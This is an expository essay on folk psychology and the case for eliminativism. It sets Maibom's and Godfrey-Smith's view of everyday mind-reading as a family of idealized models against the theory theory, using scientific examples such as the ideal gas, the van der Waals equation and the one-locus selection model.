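# Folk psychology as a family of idealized models

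## Folk psychology, the theory view and the case against belief

Folk psychology is the everyday ability to describe, explain and predict people by attributing mental states to them. For example, a friend might explain why a woman walked to a café by saying that she wanted coffee and believed the café was open. The explanation combines a desire, which gives her a goal, with a belief about how to achieve it. Nearly every adult has this ability, and judges, teachers and therapists depend on it as much as friends do.

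Beliefs and desires are among the states that Bertrand Russell named propositional attitudes. Each has a content that we can state in a that-clause. One person believes that the café is open, another hopes that it is open, and a third, whose rival owns it, fears that it is open. The content need not be true. If a woman goes to the café because she believes it is open, her belief explains why she went even if the café closed an hour earlier.

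Philosophers disagree about what this ability rests on. Many hold that people understand one another by applying a theory of how minds work, a view called the theory theory. Some who accept this view argue that the theory people apply is false and that beliefs and desires therefore do not exist, a position called eliminativism. Heidi Maibom and Peter Godfrey-Smith hold instead that people use models, simplified structures that they compare with a real person to understand that person. Their proposal bears on eliminativism because the case against belief starts from the theory theory.

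### The theory theory and its rival

The theory theory sounds odd at first because nobody who explains a friend's trip to the café feels that she is applying a theory, and people report their own beliefs without any sense of inferring them. In *What is folk psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) trace the idea to a story told by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and to the way cognitive scientists explain mental abilities.

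Sellars published the story in 1956, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He imagines ancestors whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. They can discuss what a man does and what his utterances mean, but they have no words for thoughts. Sellars calls their language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had argued that the idea of hidden mental episodes is a mistake. Then a genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing aloud. To explain this, he proposes that speech is the end of a process that begins with silent inner episodes, which he models on speech. On this theory, when a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats, the true cause of his eating, given his hunger, is an inner counterpart of that sentence. Jones adds that inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound, but the inner episodes have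 meaning as spoken sentences do, in that they are about things.

Later in the story people turn the theory on themselves. At first Dick works out what he is thinking from his own behaviour, using the same evidence that his neighbour Tom has. Jones then trains him, applauding when the behaviour bears out what Dick says about his thoughts and frowning when it does not, until Dick can report them fairly reliably without watching himself. So people could speak of their own thoughts as readily as they do now even if the words they used came from a theory. Sellars compared thoughts to the molecules in a gas, whose existence people infer from the way the gas behaves, but he warned that it would be "most misleading" to say outright that concepts of thinking are theoretical concepts. He also thought that the framework Jones invented was correct. Stich and Ravenscroft point to a possibility that Sellars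 did not stress, which is that Jones might have been entirely wrong. Every report anyone has ever made of a thought would then be false.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, David Lewis (1972) turned the myth into an account of what mental words mean. He starts with all the platitudes about mental states, including how they arise from what people perceive, affect one another and lead to action. Everyone knows these platitudes, and knows that everyone else knows them. One is that a driver who sees the light turn green usually comes to believe that it has turned green, and another is that toothache is a kind of pain. Lewis treats the whole collection as a theory that introduces the words "belief", "desire" and "pain", much as a story can introduce names. In his example, a detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and recounts what each of them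 did. Nobody has used these names before, so the listeners know what they mean only from the story. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

The general recipe is short. Write the theory as T[t], where t stands for the list of new terms. Put variables in place of the new terms and the result is T[x], a formula that contains only words people already understood. The new terms then name whatever uniquely satisfies the formula:

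t = the one and only x such that T[x]

On this account, "belief" names whichever state plays the role that the platitudes give to belief. Lewis expected brain science to find that state, much as the listeners identified Plum. But the term could also name nothing, just as "X" names nobody if no three people did anything like what the detective describes. The detective's story can put someone in the attic at 11:17 when the true time was 11:37 and still pick out the culprits, and Lewis likewise requires only that most of the platitudes be true. If common-sense psychology is false as a whole, though, none of its terms names anything. Lewis agreed that nobody ever invented mental words as Jones did, but he called Jones's story a good myth if the words mean what they would have meant had it been true.

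Ordinary people cannot state the theory that they supposedly apply, let alone teach it to their children. The second source addresses this problem. Cognitive scientists routinely explain an ability by positing information that guides it without the person's awareness, as when speakers judge sentences by grammatical rules that they could not write down. Theory theorists suppose that a tacit theory of minds guides people's dealings with one another in the same way. They disagree about its origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), some credit a specialized mental mechanism, often an innate one, while others think that each child builds the theory from evidence, revising it as a scientist would.

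The main rival to the theory theory is simulation theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, its modern form dates from two 1986 papers, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal. It holds that people understand others by applying their own thinking to the other person's situation. To predict where the woman will go, her friend imagines wanting coffee and believing that the café is open, and lets his own decision-making work on these pretend states. He reaches a decision to go to the café, but instead of acting on it, he predicts that she will go there. The method succeeds if he has imagined her beliefs and desires correctly and her mind works enough like his. He needs no laws about how minds work, because his own mind does what such laws would describe. Some philosophers combine the two views and hold that people use both theory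 and simulation.

### Two meanings of "folk psychology"

Writers often use "folk psychology" for whatever underlies people's everyday psychological skills, and Stich and Ravenscroft show that this usage covers two different things. They begin with the skills themselves. People describe one another's states of mind, use them to explain actions, and predict what others will do. They also anticipate behavior without saying anything, as when a baseball umpire sees a furious manager coming and retreats. And they recognize certain generalizations as obvious, for instance that someone who wants a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

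In what Stich and Ravenscroft call the internal sense, folk psychology is the body of information in the head that produces these performances. In the external sense, it is a collection of the things people say and accept about minds, or a tidy theory that entails them. Linguists face the same choice with grammar. Some expect a grammar only to summarize which sentences speakers accept, while others expect it to describe the rules in speakers' heads that produce those judgments.

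The internal and external accounts need not match. If simulation theory is right, people predict one another without a theory of minds in their heads, but they still assent to the platitudes, and a philosopher could organize these into a theory. People who do use a tacit theory might need lessons in psychology to recognize its principles, just as most speakers would need lessons in linguistics to follow a statement of their own grammar. On the external account, several systems may cover the platitudes equally well and equally simply, and then nothing determines which of them is *the* folk theory.

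### The argument that beliefs do not exist

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, made the best-known case against belief. He speaks of a body of lore that everyone tacitly commands, which suits the internal sense, although he reconstructs its laws from the explanations that people give aloud. In outline the argument runs:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, which people apply when they explain and predict one another.
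2. "Belief", "desire" and the other terms of this theory get their meaning from its laws.
3. The theory is badly false.
4. So its terms name nothing. There are no beliefs or desires, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once supposed burning things to give off.

Churchland thinks premise 1 so obvious that he calls it a mystery why philosophers took so long to notice it. Explanations need laws, at least rough ones, and he finds that the laws of folk psychology have the same form as those of physics. A physicist says that a body has a mass of *n* kilograms, and a number fills the gap; an ordinary speaker says that a person believes that *p*, and a proposition fills it. Physical laws exploit relations between numbers, and folk-psychological laws exploit relations between propositions, such as one following from another. He sets laws of these two kinds side by side:

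- For any *x*, *f* and *m*: if *x* has a mass of *m* and a net force of *f* acts on *x*, then *x* accelerates at *f/m*.
- For any *x*, *p* and *q*: if *x* desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and is able to bring it about that *q*, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, *x* brings it about that *q*.

Let *x* be the woman, *p* that she has coffee, and *q* that she goes to the café. She believes the café is open, so she believes she will have coffee if she goes. It follows from the law that, other things being equal, she goes.

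Churchland concludes from premise 2 that introspection cannot settle whether beliefs exist. People who introspect apply concepts they have acquired, and introspection is only as good as the theory those concepts come from. People once felt certain that they could see the starry sphere turn around them every night. He thinks a person's certainty that she has beliefs may be just as misplaced.

Premise 3 is the attack on folk psychology, and Churchland supports it with three complaints. One is that folk psychology leaves most of mental life unexplained, including mental illness, the function of sleep, why some people are more intelligent than others, and how a fielder catches a fly ball on the run. He considers learning the most serious gap. Folk psychology describes learning as storing and handling propositional attitudes, but a child has to learn how to handle them in the first place. Infants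 and animals also learn without language, and Churchland doubts that a theory built around sentence-like contents could address how they do it.

Churchland also argues that folk psychology has stagnated. People once meant it literally when they explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. Over two or three thousand years they have come to use such explanations only for human beings and the higher animals. Even there Churchland sees no progress, because the Greeks used essentially the same folk psychology and people today explain behaviour with it hardly better than Sophocles did. He counts this against the theory because it faces a great backlog of puzzles and has made little progress on them, whereas a perfect theory would not need to change.

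Churchland's last complaint is that folk psychology fits poorly with the rest of science, which is where he thinks it does worst. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together form a single account of what human beings are and how they move and perceive. Belief and desire have no place in that account, and Churchland sees no sign that work in neuroscience will change this. He compares folk psychology to alchemy at the time when modern chemistry was taking form. The alchemists explained metals by spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur", and they had some control over their materials, but he says they owed it more to craft passed from master to apprentice than to the theory. Success in everyday prediction might likewise be weak evidence for the folk theory of mind.

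Churchland's conclusion is more cautious than line 4 suggests. At that stage of the argument, he claims only that the complaints make folk psychology a serious candidate for elimination. Showing that a theory is false also doesn't show that its terms refer to nothing, since people often correct a theory and still accept that its objects exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light with demons. Physicists changed their account of light drastically when they identified it with electromagnetic radiation, but nobody concluded that light doesn't exist. People did reject demons, because nothing in the modern understanding of mental disorder resembles a malevolent spirit. Eliminativists expect belief to turn out like demons. On Lewis's account of meaning, for that to happen the platitudes would have to be so far from the truth that no brain state, however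 generously described, came near to playing the part of belief.

If eliminativism were true, the consequences would reach well beyond philosophy of mind. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Stich and Ravenscroft observe that if there are no wants or thoughts, neither answer can be right. They quote Jerry Fodor, who thought the truth of eliminativism might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Mental fictionalists, who regard talk of inner mental states as a useful fiction, would keep talking about wants and thoughts even if there were none.

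All of this depends on premise 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the theory theory as the major premise of the standard argument for eliminativism. Words can get their meaning from the laws of a theory only if there is a theory, and only something that makes claims can be false. Stich and Ravenscroft illustrate this with Fodor's picture of a little man in the head who looks up how to tie shoes in a book. A book of instructions can serve him well or badly, but it is neither true nor false. Suppose the book he consults about other people also contains only instructions. Then, as they put it, "if folk psychology makes no claims, it makes no false claims", and premise 3 cannot be right.

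An eliminativist could assume less. She could target the external theory, which a philosopher assembles from the platitudes, and leave open what goes on in people's heads. Or she could assume only that people have concepts of mental states, and that these concepts attribute to the states properties that nothing real has. Either way, her argument still requires someone to be committed to something false about beliefs. A theory by its nature involves such a commitment, but a model, as Maibom and Godfrey-Smith understand it, is a structure that people compare with the world for various purposes, and it contains no claims of its own. If the friend uses a model to explain the walk to the café, a critic who denies that the woman believed anything must first show that the explanation commits someone to a false claim.

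## How scientific models differ from theories

Philosophers worked out the difference between models and theories by studying physics and biology, and only later applied it to folk psychology. Ronald Giere, an American philosopher of science, did much of this work and turned to everyday psychology in 1996. The psychologist Alison Gopnik was one of the theory theorists who think that children build their theory of minds the way scientists would. According to *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (Andrews, Spaulding and Westra, 2020), Giere did not object to comparing children to scientists, but he thought Gopnik was wrong about what scientists build.

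On the picture he rejected, a theory is a set of general statements. Some summarize what people observe, and others concern things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, adds that theories have truth conditions, which is the feature that matters most for eliminativism. The statements are true only if the world is a certain way, and otherwise they are false. A single piece of copper that shrank when heated would falsify "all copper expands with heat". Churchland's laws of belief and desire fit this picture well.

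Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, argues that even the laws of physics are not exactly true of real things. According to the law of the pendulum, the time of a swing depends only on the pendulum's length and the strength of gravity. No real pendulum obeys this exactly, because air slows the bob and wide swings take longer than narrow ones. A physicist could add "other things being equal", but any list of those other things will be incomplete, and without a list nothing could count as a counterexample to the law. Giere would keep the law simple and treat it as part of the description of an imaginary pendulum that obeys it exactly. The qualifications then concern which real pendulums are similar enough to the imaginary one.

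Churchland's law about the woman and her coffee has a qualification of the same kind, "barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies". On Giere's treatment, the law would be exactly true of an imaginary agent, and the open question would be how closely the woman resembles that agent.

### Models and the claims people make with them

A model in this sense is a hypothetical structure that people compare with a real system, called its target. Some models are physical objects, like the tin and cardboard model that James Watson used to work out the structure of DNA, but most exist only in descriptions and equations. Giere compares these to a planned trip to the supermarket. The plan has a route and a shopping list, and it is still a plan if an emergency keeps the planner at home and the trip never happens.

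Frigg (2023), in *Models and Theories*, explains Giere's account with an example from mechanics textbooks. A block sits between two walls, joined to each by a spring, and can move only from side to side. There is no friction, the springs weigh nothing and the walls are perfectly rigid. The force on the block is

F = −kx

where x is the block's distance from the midpoint and k measures the stiffness of the springs. Nothing in the world is like this in every respect. The equation is true of the imaginary block, but only because the textbook defines the block as something that obeys it. Someone who writes all this down has so far made no claim about any real thing. Giere notes that the same equation also serves for a pendulum with a small swing, the end of a flexible beam and a molecule of two atoms.

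A physicist makes a claim about a real system when she says that a lead block in her laboratory moves very nearly as the imaginary block does. Giere calls such a claim a theoretical hypothesis. It specifies in which respects a real system and a model are similar, and how closely. To support her hypothesis, the physicist can mention that she greased the rail, that her steel springs weigh little compared with the block, and that the walls are part of a massive concrete building. To test it, she calculates from the model how long the block should take to move back and forth, and then times the real one. If the two times differ by more than she allowed for, her hypothesis is false, but the imaginary block still obeys its equation and may resemble some other real block.

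The person who states a hypothesis chooses the respects in which the model should resemble its target. Watson's hypothesis about his tin and cardboard model concerned how the parts of DNA are arranged, not what they are made of. The model's angles were slightly off, but they were close enough for him to conclude that DNA is a double helix. Giere considers that conclusion entirely legitimate, although nobody at the time could observe the helix directly. So calling something a model does not amount to denying that its parts have real counterparts.

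Hypotheses also bring back disputes about whether scientists' terms refer to anything, which Giere hoped to avoid by speaking of similarity instead of truth. Toon (2012), in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, replies that a hypothesis is a piece of language. Watson's hypothesis used terms such as "base pair" and could succeed only if they referred to something. Likewise, if a hypothesis about the woman in the café uses the word "belief" for one of her states, an eliminativist can ask whether that word refers to anything.

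### Similarity or an exact match

The American philosopher Patrick Suppes put models at the centre of science before Giere did. He argued in 1960 that the concept of a model is "the same in mathematics and the empirical sciences", and his work gave rise to the semantic view of theories, on which a theory is a family of models rather than a set of sentences. Giere also treats a theory as a family of models, together with hypotheses that link those models to the world. But Suppes and most of his successors take models to be mathematical structures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* singles out Giere as the exception.

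A structure in this sense consists of a set of objects and the relations among them, with everything else about them left out. For example, three sisters of different ages can be paired with the numbers 1, 2 and 3, from youngest to eldest. One sister is older than another exactly when her number is larger, so the sisters ordered by age and the numbers ordered by size have the same structure. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. Many defenders of the semantic view hold that a model represents its target through an isomorphism or some related mapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) credits this approach with showing how scientists can turn a fact about the model into a claim about the target, and with helping to explain why mathematics applies to the world.

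Giere objects that scientists knowingly use models that do not exactly match their targets. The imaginary block moves without friction and the lead block does not, and textbooks say so. Requiring an exact match is therefore too strict, whereas requiring similarity allows for the difference. Defenders of structural accounts have responded with looser mappings, such as partial isomorphism, which need to match only some of the relations.

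Similarity, however, is so loose a notion that it can seem empty. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things are alike in some respect. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and denied that the trail is a picture of him, since the ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw anyone. Giere accepts the point. In his view, models represent parts of the world only because scientists use them to do so for particular purposes, and scientists specify which similarities they have in mind.

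Toon thinks that even stating a similarity for a purpose is not enough to make one thing represent another. Suppose a customer inspects one car, learns that another came off the same production line, and concludes that the second has the same engine size and top speed. She has stated a similarity for a purpose, but she is only comparing two cars, and neither represents the other. The example counts against Giere's account of representation, but not against his distinction between a structure and the claims people make by comparing it with the world. That distinction is the part of his view that bears on eliminativism.

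Godfrey-Smith regards the looseness of models as a strength. A biologist who does not yet understand a system can describe an imaginary one and say that the real one is "something like this", without deciding in advance which details apply to it. Two scientists can use the same model for the same target and disagree about how much of the model corresponds to anything inside the target. But he does not accept Giere's view that all theorizing works this way. In *Reduction in Real Life*, he describes model-building as an indirect strategy, common where a system is complex and researchers do not yet know its parts. They study a simple imaginary system first and then ask how it resembles the real one. As they learn more, their description of a model can turn into a description of the actual mechanism. If he is right, some sciences offer theories in the traditional sense, so the fact that science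 uses models is not enough to show that folk psychology is a model.

### Two models of one gas

The ideal gas is a familiar model whose assumptions everyone knows to be false. Its molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. For one mole of gas, which is about 6 × 10²³ molecules, the pressure P depends on the volume V and the temperature T:

P = RT / V

R is a constant, the same for every gas. In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published an equation that corrects for both assumptions:

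P = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

The number b allows for the room that the molecules take up, and a allows for the attraction between them. For carbon dioxide b is about 0.0427 litres per mole, and a is about 3.64 in units of litres, bars and moles. At 350 kelvin, or 77 °C, RT comes to 29.1, and the two equations give these pressures for one mole:

| Volume | Ideal gas | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 litres | 2.91 bar | 2.89 bar |
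| 1 litre | 29.1 bar | 26.8 bar |
| 0.1 litres | 291 bar | 144 bar |

In ten litres the results differ by less than one per cent, and a chemist would normally use the simpler equation. In one litre the ideal gas law gives a pressure about nine per cent higher, which may or may not matter to her. In a tenth of a litre it gives twice the pressure, and the actual pressure of carbon dioxide is close to the lower figure. An engineer who used the ideal gas law to choose a tank would badly misjudge how much gas it could hold at a given pressure.

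The assumptions matter more as the volume shrinks. The correction b is about 4 per cent of a litre, but 43 per cent of a tenth of a litre. At the smallest volume, this correction alone would raise the pressure from 291 to about 508 bar. Attraction then lowers it by 364 bar, because the attraction term grows a hundredfold when the volume shrinks to a tenth. At large volumes both corrections are tiny, so a chemist can ignore them.

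In Giere's terms, the chemist can frame one hypothesis for each volume, stating that carbon dioxide in that volume has nearly the pressure of an ideal gas. The hypothesis is true for ten litres and false for a tenth of a litre. Both hypotheses use the same model, in which molecules take up no room. Chemists already know that this assumption is false when they use the model, rather than discovering it by compressing carbon dioxide. They accept it wherever the resulting error is small enough for their purpose.

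The van der Waals equation is an idealized model too. In the equation for carbon dioxide, the pressure rises without limit as the volume of a mole shrinks towards 0.0427 litres, yet a mole of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) takes up only about 0.028 litres.

### Why scientists distort their models

An idealization is a deliberate distortion or omission that makes a model easier to use or shows what matters. Many models contain both. Astronomers who calculate the orbits of planets omit the planets' colour and chemistry, and distort their shape by treating them as perfect spheres. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), distinguishes types of idealization that differ mainly in why scientists introduce the distortion and whether they mean to remove it.

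In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem because they cannot yet solve the full one. Galileo worked this way, and a physicist does so today when she first calculates how a puck slides over ice without friction. She hopes to add friction later, much as van der Waals added molecular size and attraction to the ideal gas model.

Minimalist idealization keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon, and scientists who use it don't plan to add the rest. For example, the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market uses only one factor, that sellers know more than buyers about a car's faults, to explain why used cars sell for so much less than new ones. Real prices also depend on mileage, fashion and the cost of repairs. Adding these would make the model more realistic but make it harder to see how much the difference in knowledge can explain by itself.

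In multiple-models idealization, scientists use several models of the same thing although the models contradict one another. Giere's example is water. Physicists who study diffusion treat water as a collection of molecules, while engineers who study its flow through pipes treat it as a continuous fluid, with no gaps at any scale. Giere sees no conflict in using both models, since each serves its own purpose, but he says that water really consists of molecules. His reason is that physicists can use the molecular model to explain, at least in principle, why a mass of molecules behaves like a continuous fluid, but they cannot use the continuous model to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles as molecules strike them.

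In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley objects that Weisberg's minimalist category is too minimal, and that the multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which researchers run a group of models on one question, as climate scientists do. Even so, the reasons for a distortion affect which complaints about a model are fair. For example, Churchland objected that folk psychology has hardly improved since the Greeks. This objection has more force if folk psychology is a Galilean idealization, whose users should have restored some of the missing detail by now, than if it is a minimalist model, whose users never meant to restore it.

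It is harder to say what entitles scientists to rely on assumptions they know to be false. Mäki (2020) writes that science seems to have made much of its progress "thanks to—or despite" idealizations, and that they continue to puzzle philosophers. A common answer is that scientists could remove the distortions step by step and check that the results change as they should. This works in the gas example, where the van der Waals equation shows when the ideal gas law is safe to use. But the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that scientists cannot remove some distortions without destroying the whole model. Luo and Chua (2026) respond that philosophers have set too strict a standard for removing idealizations. Drawing on examples from physics, they argue that scientists can also check a distorted model by relating it to other models or through measurement, even when they cannot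 make it realistic.

### Many imaginary systems in one model

Godfrey-Smith points out that what scientists call "a" model is usually a whole class of imaginary systems that they build from the same parts according to the same pattern, rather than a single system such as a block on springs. His example is the one-locus model of natural selection, which biologists use to study how selection changes a population.

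A locus is the place of a gene on a chromosome. Suppose the gene comes in two variants, A and B. Each organism inherits one copy from each parent, so it is AA, AB or BB. Each type has a fitness, written w, which measures how well its members survive and reproduce. In the simplest form of the model the population is infinitely large, its members mate at random and no other gene matters. If A makes up a share p of all copies of the gene, its share in the next generation is

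p′ = [p² w(AA) + p(1 − p) w(AB)] / W

where W is the average fitness of the population:

W = p² w(AA) + 2p(1 − p) w(AB) + (1 − p)² w(BB)

With random mating, a share p² of the young are AA and 2p(1 − p) are AB. Only half of the gene copies in the AB organisms are A, so the factor of 2 cancels in their term in the first formula. Dividing by W makes the shares add up to one again.

These formulas do not describe any particular population, not even an imaginary one. A biologist gets an imaginary population by filling in the fitnesses and a starting value for p, and what happens next depends heavily on what she fills in:

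| w(AA) | w(AB) | w(BB) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | A replaces B |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | Both survive, with B at about 9 per cent |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | The variant that starts out more common takes over |

Biologists use populations like the one in the middle row to understand sickle-cell disease. Someone with two copies of the sickle-cell variant becomes seriously ill, but someone with one copy has some protection against malaria. In the imaginary population, B never disappears, even though every BB organism dies without offspring. Similarly, the sickle-cell variant makes up around a tenth of the copies of the gene in parts of Africa where malaria is common. The other two rows would be useless for understanding sickle-cell disease. A biologist who found that they did not fit would try different fitnesses before considering giving up the one-locus model.

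Someone who knows a model well can build the case she needs, say how it will behave and compare it with other cases, as well as state the model's equations. Some modellers begin with a system's parts rather than an equation. They work out how the parts might interact and may never arrive at a general principle. Godfrey-Smith notes that scientists use the word "model" loosely, for one imaginary system, a class of such systems or the concepts they use to describe them.

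He thinks ordinary people have a similar skill with minds. They know the general pattern in which perception shapes beliefs, and beliefs and desires together produce action. A friend explaining why a woman walked to the café fills in that pattern with her wish for coffee and her belief that the café was open.

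## Maibom's account: knowing several models instead of a set of laws

A physicist who holds a theory can usually write down its laws. If the friend who explained the walk to the café also holds a theory, he should be able to write down the laws of belief and desire. But people who try this produce only a few laws, and those are close to trivial, such as that people usually do what they think will get them what they want, and perhaps that people avoid pain.

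Theory theorists commonly answer that people know the real laws tacitly, as speakers know the grammar of their language. As Martin Davies describes this answer, a person may even lack the concepts needed to state the theory she uses. Heidi Maibom rejected it while she still thought that theories consist of laws. She later gave up that view of theories too, which led to her account of folk psychology as a set of models.

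### A law that people accept but seldom state

Maibom (2000) had planned to argue in her doctoral thesis that folk psychology rests on a theory that is innate and known tacitly, but she ended up defending neither claim. She kept a fairly strict notion of a theory as a body of lawlike generalizations whose terms refer to things that explain the data. She objected to counting any body of knowledge as a theory, as some theory theorists do, because people who simulate others draw on knowledge too. That usage would make it hard to distinguish the theory theory from its main rival, simulation theory.

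Her specimen of a folk-psychological law is a fuller version of Churchland's law about desire and action. Suppose a person wants something and believes that a certain action would bring it about. Then she performs the action, provided that:

- she does not know of another way to get it that she likes as much or better;
- no other want of hers overrides this one;
- she knows how to perform the action;
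- she is able to perform it;
- she does not think it would cost her something else that she wants at least as much.

If the woman wants coffee and thinks she can get it at the café but stays at home, one of these provisos has probably failed. She may have found coffee in the cupboard, or she may be expecting a parcel.

Maibom compares people's grasp of this law with their grasp of grammar. An English speaker who hears "Whom does John like?" understands "whom" as the object of "like", even though it comes first. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky derive the sentence from "John likes whom?" and hold that "whom" leaves a silent marker, called a trace, in its old position when it moves to the front. On their account, every competent speaker knows about traces, but hardly anyone who has not studied linguistics has heard of them.

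Philosophers disagree about what makes such knowledge tacit, and Maibom tries three proposals. Chomsky holds that it differs from ordinary belief only in that the speaker is unaware of it. Stephen Stich adds that tacit knowledge is largely cut off from a person's other beliefs, so nobody can work out a grammar by reflecting on what she tacitly knows about traces. Davies uses Gareth Evans's condition on thoughts. Someone who can think that the cat is on the mat and that the girl is in the garden can also think that the girl is on the mat. Untrained speakers cannot recombine the notion of a trace in this way, although their speech depends on it.

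By all of these standards, Maibom concludes, people know folk psychology in the ordinary way. Children in experiments explain that someone who did not see an object being moved does not know where it is, and adults remark that people like flattery. What people learn elsewhere also changes how they explain behaviour. A greengrocer may attribute her own to unconscious wishes, an idea from psychoanalysis. People can also use what they know to plot, as Iago does when he plants Desdemona's handkerchief on Cassio for Othello to see, knowing what jealousy does to a man and how to provoke it. Finally, people can recombine the concepts freely, since anything a person can believe she can also hope or fear.

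A linguist can state the rule about traces and reason with it, which might seem to undermine the comparison. Maibom replies that the linguist has this knowledge in two separate forms. She spoke English before she studied it, and a head injury could destroy her explicit account of traces without affecting her speech. Nobody learns about belief in two such stages. Children seem to acquire the concept of belief together with the principles that involve it.

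The weakest part of this case is the appeal to what people accept. Maibom knew of no experiment on whether people recognize such laws, and asked her readers to judge from their own case. Most would probably accept the law with its five provisos, but they may do so because they have just imagined someone in that position and found that her actions fit the law. If so, they need not have known the law beforehand. Maibom also had to work with laws that philosophers had already stated, whereas a tacit theory of mind might use concepts as unfamiliar as the trace. She granted that such a theory would reopen the question, but nobody had produced one.

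Her conclusion made the original problem harder, since people can normally put their ordinary knowledge into words. At the end of the thesis, Maibom lists difficulties that theory theorists still faced. Every law needs a clause exempting cases in which other things are not equal, and a person who had to consult all the laws and their exceptions could hardly interpret a friend as quickly as people do. There might also be no more than a handful of laws. Against this worry she cites the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund, who set out common-sense psychology like a treatise on geometry, with 56 axioms. One axiom is that people want to feel good and avoid feeling bad, and another is that every person wants to care for someone.

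Maibom thought the list a good starting point, but Smedslund himself held that replacing their terms with definitions turns such laws into tautologies. For example, a person becomes surprised when she experiences something she had taken for granted would not happen, but that is just what "surprised" means. A longer list of such laws does little to answer the complaint that the laws people can state are trivial.

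### From laws to models

In *The Mindreader and the Scientist* (2003), Maibom kept her view that the knowledge is ordinary and changed her view of theories. Godfrey-Smith reports the main moves, and together with the result of the thesis they give an argument of this form:

1. People understand one another by means of a theory that they know.
2. If knowing a theory means knowing its laws, people should be able to state laws that are not trivial, unless they know them only tacitly.
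3. People cannot state such laws, and their knowledge is not tacit.
4. So what they know is not a set of laws.
5. On Giere's account, scientists who know a theory know a family of models and hypotheses about which real things resemble them.
6. People can therefore have a theory of mind, and know it in the ordinary way, without knowing any interesting law.

A biologist who knows the one-locus model of natural selection is in much the same position. If asked for a law that holds of every population, she may offer something dull, such as that fitter variants tend to spread, but she can say a lot about what happens when organisms with one copy of each variant do best. The friend at the café likewise has only a platitude to offer about people in general, but he can say at once what the woman would do if she had heard that the café was closed for repairs, or if she owed the owner money, and he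 can explain why. Maibom holds that people can say what they know if they have time to reflect, and that it was a mistake to expect them to say it in universal laws.

Maibom also uses Giere's account to treat idealization in folk psychology, which helps with the exceptions that had troubled her in the thesis. If the provisos are part of the law, someone has to list them, and the list never ends. A modeller can instead imagine an agent who has one pressing want, sees one way to satisfy it and meets no interruptions, and the law holds of this agent without exception. The friend then doesn't need to remember everything that could keep a person from her coffee. He only has to notice whether the woman differs from the imaginary agent in a way that matters today.

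He still has to know about parcels, promises and bad weather to judge whether a difference matters, so the exceptions seem to reappear as knowledge he needs about when the model fits. Maibom addressed this gap between general knowledge and particular cases in her 2009 paper *In Defence of (Model) Theory Theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a core theory of mind cannot supply the knowledge of context people need to apply it, and that people who use models can adjust them to fit that knowledge.

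The encyclopedia has its own café example, in which someone wants to know what Fred will do when he finds the café closed. No law of belief and desire mentions cafés. It helps to know whether there is another one nearby and whether Fred is stubborn. Someone with a model can add these facts to an imaginary Fred, much as the biologist fills in the fitnesses, and see what he does. A defender of laws could answer that physicists also need particular facts, such as the mass of a ball, to predict anything. Maibom can reply that people need no law about stubbornness to imagine a stubborn Fred. They must still know in some form what stubbornness does to a person. If she is right, that knowledge is familiarity with cases, but people need as much of it as they would if they used laws.

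Replacing laws with models does not settle whether folk psychological knowledge is tacit, because a person could know either one tacitly. Godfrey-Smith agrees that Maibom removed one argument for calling the knowledge tacit, but leaves the question open. The encyclopedia describes the models as tacit and unconscious, which conflicts with what Maibom argued in 2003. The claim that the knowledge is ordinary therefore still depends on the tests in the thesis.

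Others were revising the theory theory in the same direction. In *The modeler in the crib*, Glennan (2005) accepts that children's activities closely parallel those of scientists, but argues that both are model builders more than theorists. Maibom, too, counted her view as a form of the theory theory, as the title of her 2009 paper shows.

### The waiter and his customer

In *Social Systems* (2007), Maibom argued that the belief-desire model is only one of several that people use in everyday life. Andrews and colleagues report that she distinguishes three kinds:

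- Models of goal-directed behaviour relate what someone does to a goal. An onlooker who sees a man running after a bus might use one to predict that he will bang on the door.
- Social-normative models describe what people do as holders of a role in an institution, such as a judge, a nurse or a bus driver.
- Folk-psychological models, which include the belief-desire model, describe what people do in terms of their mental states.

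Maibom's example of a social-normative model concerns a customer in a restaurant. The customer knows what waiters are supposed to do, so she can predict that her waiter will take her order and bring the food, whether he loves the job or detests it. She could try to work out what he believes and wants, but getting it right or wrong would make little difference. Maibom suggests that she would need to think about his beliefs and desires only if he did something very odd for a waiter, such as sitting down at her table and eating her dinner.

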